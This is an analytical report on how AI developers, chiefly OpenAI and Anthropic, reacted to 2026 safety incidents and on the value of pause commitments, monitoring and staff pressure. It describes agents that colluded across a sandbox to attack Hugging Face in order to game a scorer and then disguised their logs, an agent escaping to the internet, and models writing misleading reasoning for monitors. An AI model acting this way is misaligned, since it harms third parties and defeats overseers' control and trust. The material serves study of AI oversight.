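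Shlegeris told Wiblin that a company that catches a model trying to escape, and keeps using it, might even feel safer than it did before the attempt. The attempt failed, and engineers can use the record of it to train better detectors.

Shlegeris was mostly thinking of a company whose AIs do nearly all its research, perhaps 100,000 of them running 15 times faster than a person. Switching them off would be like losing 1.5 million researchers. Developers in 2026 had less to lose by stopping, so that year was an easier test of whether evidence of danger persuades them to stop.

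### OpenAI's two pauses

In one 2026 case, OpenAI did more or less what Shlegeris had predicted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved its training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

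The break-in at Hugging Face was much harder to treat as routine. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a hacking test, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that mistakes in the test made impossible, and were looking for another way to get a passing score. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and some disguised what they were doing in the records of their actions.

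| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| July 8–13 | Agents communicate secretly and attack Hugging Face | Stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use internet tools |
| By early August | The investigation continues | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
| August 7 | Tests suggest that Astra may have critical hacking abilities | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
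| August 18 | OpenAI announces the two-week pause | Kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| August 28 | New security requirements are in place | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | More tests confirm Astra's abilities | Judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| September 20 | An agent in training reaches the public internet | Stopped that training run |
| September 25 | OpenAI discloses the new incident | Announced a wider pause for its most capable models |
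| October 1 | The second pause ends | Resumed work |

OpenAI made these pauses even though it was preparing to sell shares to the public and its closest rival had not stopped. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety. But the pauses were short, and customers kept their access to ChatGPT while other research and product work continued.

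The prediction about patches seems to have held up better. OpenAI restarted the large run ten days after announcing that it was on hold. Twenty-three days after the restart, an agent in training got onto the public internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company admitting that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not do this.

OpenAI had also used the July incident in its case for releasing its next model in September, arguing that the new model was safer, much as Shlegeris's company felt safer on Wednesday. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test based on the break-in, which gave models very difficult hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. That may be a real improvement,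 but Astra may also have recognised the test.

People also interpreted the break-in very differently. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, compared it with the worst cheating known six months earlier and wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected agents to be able to set up a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company within about six months. One reader thought, more simply, that the system was trying very hard to finish its task and that secrecy helped. METR's findings fit both views. The agents were trying to pass the test, not to gain power, but they cooperated on a huge scale to do it and worked on hiding the evidence. An executive who prefers the milder view can say that OpenAI gave its models an impossible test and they cheated.

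The September incident was a warning, but it was also evidence that OpenAI's alarm system worked. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, which reached staff three minutes later. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones, and a developer that cared only about appearances could have fixed the gap and carried on. OpenAI instead decided never to restart the affected training run and planned a new one with more work on alignment.

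OpenAI's new rules are better evidence of a higher safety budget than its pauses, because the company keeps paying for the rules after training resumes, for example for the computing power its monitors use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models, including every internal use that involved tools. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that training jobs now run offline and stop automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt the output of models in research within 35 seconds of giving the order.

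Shlegeris was right that a developer would patch its systems and carry on, but evidence of danger changed OpenAI's spending more than his argument suggested it would. OpenAI made that change only after a serious attack on another company.

### Why Anthropic did not pause

Anthropic's models had also reached real outside systems during tests. 北京商报 reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs in July and August and disclosed three incidents. Two affected companies had not noticed the incidents until Anthropic told them.

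On August 14, four days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic took the opposite position. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, because these prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Its incidents were also milder than OpenAI's. Its models had gained access they should not have had, but they had been given an internet connection by mistake and had not broken out of a sealed environment.

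Anthropic also argued against stopping alone. In February, it had withdrawn an earlier promise to pause. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, it reasoned that the world becomes less safe if one company stops while its rivals race ahead.

Altman's reason for pausing was that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' capabilities outpaced its work on safety and alignment. He said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters the company wanted to be extremely confident that it understood what its models could do and that they met rising standards of alignment.

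Both companies applied the same rule of continuing if their safeguards were good enough, but they reached different conclusions about whether they were. Their actions also differed less than the headlines suggested. Besides moving engineers to security work, Anthropic paused non-essential training and froze the setup of some reinforcement learning environments, according to 北京商报. OpenAI kept training smaller models while its largest run was on hold.

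Anthropic had found its three incidents by searching old records, so its safeguards at the time had not stopped them. This weakened its case for continuing, which depended on improvements with a short track record. OpenAI's experience shows the danger of relying on such improvements, since it too decided in late August that its new safeguards were sufficient and had to stop again in September. This does not prove that Anthropic was wrong, because its systems were different and a pause would have been a waste if its safeguards worked.

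A developer can also respond to frightening evidence by asking everyone to slow down. Both companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about AI systems that could soon automate AI research. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the letter acknowledges that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. A developer could sign it sincerely if it accepts the danger but can't risk losing its place. Evidence of danger makes such a developer willing to give up more for safety if its rivals do too, but may barely change what it will give up alone.

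### What made OpenAI stop?

The evidence itself, OpenAI's own written rules, bad publicity and fear of the law could each have led the company to pause. They arrived within about a month of each other, so it is hard to separate their effects, but the dates help to do so.

OpenAI's written rules explain the restrictions on Astra well. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets a "Critical" level of capability, at which a model needs safeguards during development even if the company does not plan to release it. For hacking, one way to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company concluded one night that it could not rule this out for Astra and announced new restrictions the next day, August 7. The attack on Hugging Face does not explain why OpenAI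 singled out Astra, because Astra had played no part in it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also says the framework required the slowdown.

But the framework cannot explain the first stop, because OpenAI halted research jobs immediately after the break-in, weeks before it reached its conclusion about Astra. On August 18 it described the two-week training pause as already over, so the pause must have begun by August 4. The framework's levels also depend on what a model can do, whether or not it has misbehaved, so a model could reach the Critical level while perfectly obedient or stay below it while badly misaligned. The rules also leave room for judgement, since OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal safety advisers.

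Official legal threats also came too late to cause the first pause. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in the first week of August, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law and instructed it to keep its records of the incidents. On August 10 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, threatening action in the Senate if they did not act themselves. A TechSpot article raised the question of how much his letter had influenced OpenAI's announcement eight days later. The letter may have affected what the company announced or how long it held back its largest run, but the two-week pause had already begun. California did not sue until November, after both pauses had ended. Fear of lawsuits could still have prompted the first pause, because OpenAI's lawyers could have seen the danger as soon as they heard about the break-in.

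The effect of publicity is harder to separate from the effect of the evidence in July, because the public learned about the break-in soon after OpenAI did. Customers and investors could read in Fortune that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, considered keeping a close watch on agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring".

The September incident is a better test. OpenAI stopped the affected training run before it told the public anything, so bad headlines did not force the decision. The motive for the wider pause is less clear. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced this pause hours after disclosing that it was reviewing unexpected behaviour by its agents on federal websites. The company may have wanted to show that it was in control. But it also said that it expected to have to "hit pause" again,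 which could worry investors, so reassurance may not have been its only aim.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic received the letter from Sanders and faced many of the same headlines, but it did not pause its most capable models. This suggests that general publicity and political threats were not enough on their own. However, OpenAI's incident was much worse, so it probably faced worse publicity and legal danger too. Two companies are too few to separate the effect of the incident itself from the effects of publicity and legal danger.

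OpenAI's public statements leave its reasons unclear. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made the work more urgent. In a written account the same day, it gave the break-in and the evidence about Astra as the two developments behind its decision. Both statements could be true, since the company may have already planned some of the work. But a company that expects lawsuits also has a reason to describe new safeguards as planned improvements instead of repairs.

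The break-in most likely caused the first stop, and the framework most likely caused the restrictions on Astra. Outside pressure probably had more effect on how much OpenAI disclosed and how long it waited before resuming. This judgement is based mainly on the dates of these events. The records that the attorneys general told OpenAI to keep might eventually show what its leaders were thinking.

METR's investigation can't answer this question, because it covered the agents' behaviour and not OpenAI's plans for preventing another attack. It is strong evidence about the attack itself, but it has limits. The investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI systems to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts, and their data missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings, though METR said it had noted wherever anything important to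 its conclusions was missing. METR also admitted that it had considered whether harsh treatment would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this had affected some of its decisions about the text.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would like future investigations to try to trace misbehaviour to the training that produced it, and to check whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so a developer that resumes training after two weeks will often do so before anyone outside the company can say whether it has fixed the right problem.

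### Do safeguards hide the warnings?

Some critics of control measures argue that if a developer pays for safety only after a frightening incident, safeguards that prevent small incidents might make a large one more likely. They point out that aviation became safe partly because fatal crashes forced governments to act on faults that engineers sometimes already knew about. If a safety team quietly catches a misbehaving model, the public doesn't see the evidence, and the company may carry on as before. Controls might also stop clumsy models but not the cleverest ones, so that the first failure anyone sees is a catastrophe.

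The Hugging Face attack gives this objection some support. OpenAI believes the safeguards it was using at the time for its public products would have prevented the attack if it had applied them to the test. But without the attack, OpenAI might not have paused in July or invited METR to investigate. The misbehaviour it found during internal use of its long-task model had a much smaller effect.

Supporters of control reply that many of the worst things a model could do would never become public accidents. A model might sabotage safety research or secretly run copies of itself on the company's computers, and nobody would find out unless the company looked for this. Supporters also doubt that a weak model will often escape and cause obvious but limited damage, because a model capable of planning would do better to wait until it had a good chance of success.

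Suppose that leaving a model unguarded has a 1% chance of leading directly to a catastrophe. It also has a 30% chance of causing a visible incident that frightens the developer into cutting a later risk from 20% to 15%. On average, this lowers the later risk by 30% of 5 percentage points, or 1.5 points. That is more than the 1 point of risk from leaving the model unguarded, so on these figures the critics are right. Now suppose that monitors would have a 15% chance of catching the model and producing an equally persuasive warning. Leaving the model unguarded then lowers the later risk by only a further 15% of 5 points, or 0.75 points, which is less than the risk it creates.

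The answer therefore depends on whether a developer takes a failed attempt as seriously as a successful one. OpenAI did in September, when it paused its most capable models after its monitors caught an agent, even though the agent seems to have done no serious harm. But OpenAI might have been less cautious without the July scandal, and one case cannot show what a developer with no earlier scandal would do.

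Monitoring also preserves the evidence when something goes wrong. METR could explain the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had kept the agents' messages and transcripts. Without them, outsiders would have known that OpenAI's models had broken into another company, but not that hundreds had worked together or that some had tried to falsify their records.

Cotra fears that the attack may have been the last clear warning, because later agents could hide their tracks better and companies could cover up problems. If so, allowing small accidents is a poor way to get warnings, because those accidents may be hidden too. It would be safer to catch more of them and require developers to report what they catch. Reporting would also answer the critics' strongest point, that evidence may change nothing if only a company's own safety team sees it, and no other company would have to be attacked first.

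## Public promises to pause or add safeguards

Evidence of danger tends to reach a developer when it has a model to sell and rivals close behind, which is a bad time to decide how much to spend on safety. An if-then commitment lets the company decide earlier, while the danger is still hypothetical and it gives up little by agreeing. Anthropic published the first policy built on such commitments, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It has since revised the policy eight times, and in February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause, which many people had seen as the policy's most important part.

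### How the promises were supposed to work

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's security levels. A model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, for example, needed ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters on its answers and stronger protection for its weights. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer.

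A promise like this gives a company a reason to start work early. Suppose a safeguard takes nine months to build, and the first model that needs it will be ready in a year. A company that has promised not to release the model without the safeguard has to start building it within three months or launch late. Without that promise, the company may not start until a test shows that the finished model is dangerous.

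When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, it said it had also hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies and that governments would turn the common practice into law. It had expected each capability threshold to be a good moment to show governments its evidence and ask them to act. Anthropic thought it would need their help because it doubted that one company could put the strongest safeguards in place alone.

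Some of this happened. Anthropic built its filters and activated ASL-3 in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. But the most ambitious part of the plan stalled. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in February 2026 that governments had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

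### Eight revisions

| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Sets safety levels and promises a pause if safeguards are not ready |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Replaces fixed tests with a general argument that a model is far from a threshold; makes it easier to relax safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
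| May 2025 | 2.2 | Narrows the protection against theft by insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Drops the promise to pause; turns the strongest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry |
| April to July 2026 | 3.1 to 3.4 | States that Anthropic may still choose to pause; redefines the threshold for automated research |

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 requirements for protecting model weights from theft by employees. ASL-3 already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2.2 extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting weapons advice from an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak anyone could copy was more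 likely to cause this than a theft, which only a few employees could carry out.

That is a reasonable argument about weapons advice. But Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month it first had to comply. If a company can remove the hardest part of a requirement when the deadline arrives, its staff have less reason to start on that part early. Karnofsky's more charitable explanation is that employees had never agreed on what the standard meant. Some thought it should stop even skilled colleagues with permission to use the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available.

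Version 3.0 changed much more. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, and it did not weaken any safeguard already in place. But SL4, RAND's standard for stopping most state attackers, is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also removed a threshold for models that could do the job of an entry-level researcher. Under the old policy, if a model had reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

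In place of the old promises, Anthropic publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of nonbinding goals, and a *Risk Report* every three to six months. In the Risk Reports, which cover some models it uses only internally, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks.

Anthropic made the change mainly because of a collective-action problem. If one company paused while the rest carried on, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that in June the company said a meaningful pause would need agreement among several well-funded developers.

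Anthropic's other reasons were that Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that the thresholds had turned out to be hard to recognise. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A company in this position will have trouble persuading its rivals to stop, because it isn't sure that its own model is dangerous.

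### Where the old policy helped

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea for these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he is not neutral, but he is frank about the old policy's faults.

Karnofsky's best example of success is resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic's researchers had to invent filters to block them, but the company also needed help from busy people in many departments. Engineers had to fit the filters into the systems that serve customers and update them whenever those systems changed. Other employees had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been refused, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners selling Claude on other platforms ran the same filters. All of them knew from the policy that the company's leaders wanted this done, and the policy made one executive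 responsible for it. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something very like the policy, though he is unsure whether it was worth the effort.

The policy had mixed results for information security. It led Anthropic to build up its security team faster and to limit how much data could leave its computers, which Karnofsky considers a reasonable bet. But he worries that the focus on model weights drew effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. For example, a security engineer with a spare week could have helped meet the policy's standard by working on the data limits, but not by working on the company's email system.

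The policy worked worst at the levels Anthropic had not yet reached. Staff generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protection against state hackers, and the company's leaders thought their models might well need it within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to meet that deadline without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting it so severely that the effect would be similar. Employees could try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the deadline moved. He compares this to a five-kilometre race, where trying to beat your own best time makes you faster than trying to beat the world record.

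One Roadmap goal gives his view some support. In February 2026, Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to find jailbreaks more effectively than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company was only moderately confident of succeeding but met the goal in October. However, Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and the work did not require it to delay a model.

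Thresholds that trigger demanding measures also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had crossed them. Suppose its evaluators think there is an even chance that a model has passed a threshold. If saying yes means stopping development for a year, everyone at the company will want reasons to say no. If it only means publishing a report, it is easier to be honest. Karnofsky says he felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

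Events in November 2026 allow a rough test of this claim. The policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, for example by doubling the overall pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on November 10 Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met it.

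Anthropic therefore declared the threshold met within nine months of removing the most severe consequence of declaring it met, as Karnofsky's account would predict. But it made the announcement in a filing for its share sale, and a company that hides a known risk from investors can face lawsuits, so its lawyers may have influenced the decision as much as the new policy did.

Outsiders also doubted an earlier decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

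That review shows the value of letting outsiders in, but readers still have to take a lot on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is a fair concern. But the public can see METR's conclusion and little of the evidence behind it, which makes publishing information a weaker substitute for a promise to pause.

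### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Many people had understood the policy as a firm commitment. One critic recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had said that it tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Others said that people had relied on the promise when choosing where to work. They accepted that Anthropic would adjust the details as it learned more, but they did not consider the promise to pause one of those details.

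Karnofsky replies that he always expected large changes, and that a voluntary pause by one company was never a main aim of the project. He wanted the promises to make companies work harder on safeguards and to prepare the way for regulation. He also points to the exceptions Anthropic had written into the policy. He accepts that Anthropic gave people the wrong impression and takes significant responsibility for the change, although he says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom.

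The history of those exceptions supports the critics. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe, and not because of ordinary competition. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Someone who joined the company in 2023 therefore has a much better complaint than someone who joined in 2025 and could have read that the promise was conditional.

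A more general criticism is that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. One critic said that a pause really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders still thought it was a good idea when the time came.

This is too strong, because breaking a public promise harms the company. Staff may resign, journalists will write about it, and governments may stop trusting the company. In effect, the promise raises the company's safety budget by whatever it would lose by breaking its word. In the earlier example of three safety measures, the developer had a budget of 3 units. If it promised to adopt C, the most effective measure, and would lose 2 units by breaking that promise, it would spend up to 5. It would then adopt C if C costs 5, but break the promise if C costs 10.

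Anthropic's record fits this pattern. It kept its promise to build filters, which it could afford, and withdrew its promise to pause before it had to bear the cost of pausing. It could have made the promise harder to break. In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt had suggested that a company that wanted to bind itself could explain its policy clearly and ask its employees to hold it to that policy, or let someone else judge whether it had complied. No company had done so, which he took as evidence that none intended an extremely costly pause.

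Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. They say Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and later used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the third option, because a company that relied on the exception would be tempted to argue that it was adding very little risk even when it was adding a lot. Their case is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to pause for long, and they had already doubted that it would.

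Williams and Freund still see a loss in the weaker promises. If a company stops work because it can't make its model safe, everyone will notice the warning, but few people will notice the same admission in a long report. Other developers may also copy the weaker promises without copying the reports. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could at least have promised to assign a minimum number of staff to its Roadmap goals, or to get board approval before releasing its most capable models.

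People also disagree about how those worried about AI should have spent the past three years. One critic estimates that about 60% of the field's talent and money went into measuring dangerous capabilities and designing commitments around them, rather than persuading governments to slow AI down. Others dispute the figure, and Karnofsky thinks governments had even less interest in an immediate slowdown.

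### Promises that depend on rivals

Version 3.0 still contains some conditions under which Anthropic says it will delay its models. These conditions appear in an appendix and depend on what Anthropic's competitors do. The first two apply only to *highly capable* models, meaning models that have passed the threshold for automated research.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises | Will it delay its own models? |
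|---|---|---|
| None will soon have a highly capable model | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| All those that have one, or soon will, can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall protection | Yes, until it has done so |
| One has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

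Neither promise to delay applies in a close race where at least one rival is careless, which is the case that worries most people. The second promise is also easy to escape, because it requires strong evidence that every relevant competitor is careful enough. If Anthropic had four relevant competitors, and each independently had a 70% chance of being careful enough, there would be only a 24% chance that all four were. Even if they were, Anthropic would need evidence of it, and companies reveal little about their security.

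These promises would be more effective if rivals had also made firm ones. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they chose themselves. Zhipu's promise therefore gives outsiders little to check.

The others later wrote very different rules. In its framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind matches dangerous capabilities with recommended safeguards, but warns that it may not adopt them unless others do. Meta's framework from the same month is more firmly worded. Meta said it would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk, and would not release one that gave significant help towards causing one. In August 2025 xAI set numerical limits, which are easy to check, though its limit on dishonesty is lax. Its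 models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, on subjects such as biological weapons, and should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty.

Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 wording is only a rough guide to what they would do now. But it shows a weakness of conditional promises. If Anthropic and Google DeepMind each promise to adopt their strongest safeguards only when the other does, both can keep their promises without adopting those safeguards.

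### Greenblatt's forecast

In January 2025, more than a year before Anthropic dropped its promise, Greenblatt predicted that no frontier developer would stop for long just because it could not show that its AI was safe. He was writing about AI that can outperform top human experts at virtually any intellectual work. If a company built such a system within four years, he gave it less than a 20% chance of successfully making a *high-assurance safety case*. By this he meant a thorough argument that the company's AI would create very little risk of human extinction or a similar disaster, perhaps less than 0.25% over the company's lifetime.

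One obstacle was the risk of theft. Greenblatt thought such a case would very likely need SL5 security, and he did not expect any company to reach that level in time without severely reducing its productivity.

The other was scheming, which is hard to rule out because a scheming model would try to look safe. Greenblatt thought there was about a 15% chance that all the evidence would be favourable, and even then he could imagine lowering his estimate that a model was scheming to only around 3%. The company would still have to cut the risk about twelvefold to reach 0.25%. Control measures might help, but he saw perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction would demand more than the company could bear.

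Greenblatt estimated that, on optimistic assumptions, earlier AIs might speed up the work by adding the equivalent of six years of research. But five of those years would come from AIs so capable that the company would first have to show they would not sabotage the research.

A company that insisted on a high-assurance safety case might therefore have to pause for many years, which would end its time as a frontier developer. Greenblatt didn't think a relatively responsible company should do this, because it could use its models to reduce the danger from others. He expected the leaders of less responsible companies to reason the same way about their own companies. He thought companies would probably continue even if they believed they were creating a 5% risk of such a disaster every year, but he expected at least some to stop if the risk were above 50%.

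Nobody can settle the forecast before January 2029 unless such an AI arrives sooner, but events so far support it. No developer has shown that it has SL5 security. The company that people most expected to pause withdrew its promise 13 months later, for reasons similar to Greenblatt's. Karnofsky, an employee of that company, wrote that he did not believe any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this.

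Companies have accepted short delays more readily than some readers of the forecast might have expected. When Greenblatt wrote, few had officially said that slowing down for safety might ever be a good idea. OpenAI has since paused some of its training twice. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted the time to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment, and might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Amodei called the decision proactive and said that no security incident had prompted it.

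Anthropic made this decision after giving up its promise to pause, so a company evidently doesn't need a written promise to accept a short delay. In April it had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should. The six-week delay may also have cost Anthropic little. Its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, which doesn't suggest that investors saw a serious loss, although one day's trading is weak evidence.

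Greenblatt was forecasting a much larger sacrifice. Six weeks is about 3% of four years. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He would like the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait, which is less than a quarter of the shortest period he suggests for the law.

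## Pressure from staff, courts, governments and rival companies

In 2026 frontier developers voluntarily accepted delays of a few weeks. Anyone who wants a company to make a bigger sacrifice needs a way to leave it worse off if it refuses. Valuable employees can leave, a court can order changes, a government can fine the company or block a product, and a rival can offer to hold back if the company does too. All of these can lead a company to spend more on safety, but they also give it a reason to look for the easiest way to end the pressure.

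### Employees who are costly to lose

Suppose 20 engineers ask for a safeguard, and losing all of them would cost the company $1 billion in delays. If executives think there is a 30% chance that all 20 will resign if refused, they can justify spending up to $300 million on the safeguard. A single engineer has much less power because colleagues could cover most of the missing work. Losing one might cost only $20 million, so the same 30% chance would justify spending up to $6 million.

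Shlegeris, writing for Redwood Research, points out that employees can also choose sensible requests and judge well whether the company complies, because they work there.

The most successful staff threat at an AI company so far was about who should run it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The threat was believable because Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many also stood to lose money if OpenAI fell apart, since it was preparing to let them sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. By contrast, employees who ask for a slower release are asking for something that may lower the value of their own shares.

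Job applicants can apply pressure at less risk to themselves. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that a few of these messages almost always make those companies much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious motive to believe this, but it is plausible because developers compete hard for the same few researchers. This pressure works best for practices that applicants can see, so it probably does more to encourage published safety research than to improve the security of model weights.

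### The superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, led the team.

Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024 that the team never got close to 20%, and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Outsiders could not check this because OpenAI did not publish how it divided its computing power.

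The promise was also vague enough that OpenAI could have kept it by giving the team only a small share of its compute. If the company had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, it could have given the team 20 units at a rate of five a year. If its total compute then doubled every year, the team's share would have fallen from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that their team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. That October Miles Brundage, who led the company's work on preparing for very advanced AI, also left, and OpenAI broke up his team.

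These resignations did not get the team its computing power. People can no longer use the threat of resigning as leverage once they have left, and a company may find it easier to lose the head of a safety team than an engineer who keeps the next training run going. Leike joined Anthropic, so his departure from OpenAI helped a competitor's safety work.

The departures did change OpenAI's rules on secrecy. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that employees who left could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the threat within days. The company gave up little by doing so, and keeping the rule would have continued to embarrass it.

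A similar pledge would be easier to check today if companies published the relevant figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how a developer allocates its compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its AI agents. It includes a first set of Anthropic's own figures. A company could still inflate its safety share by counting work that mainly improves its products, so an outside assessor would need to see which projects were counted as well as the total.

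### Models that staff do not want released

By late 2026 some employees were asking for something more drastic. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

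Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want their companies to stop training new models. Several people at frontier developers told Mills that executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become. The sources are anonymous and the report does not say what share of the staff they represent, so executives can't tell from it how many people would leave.

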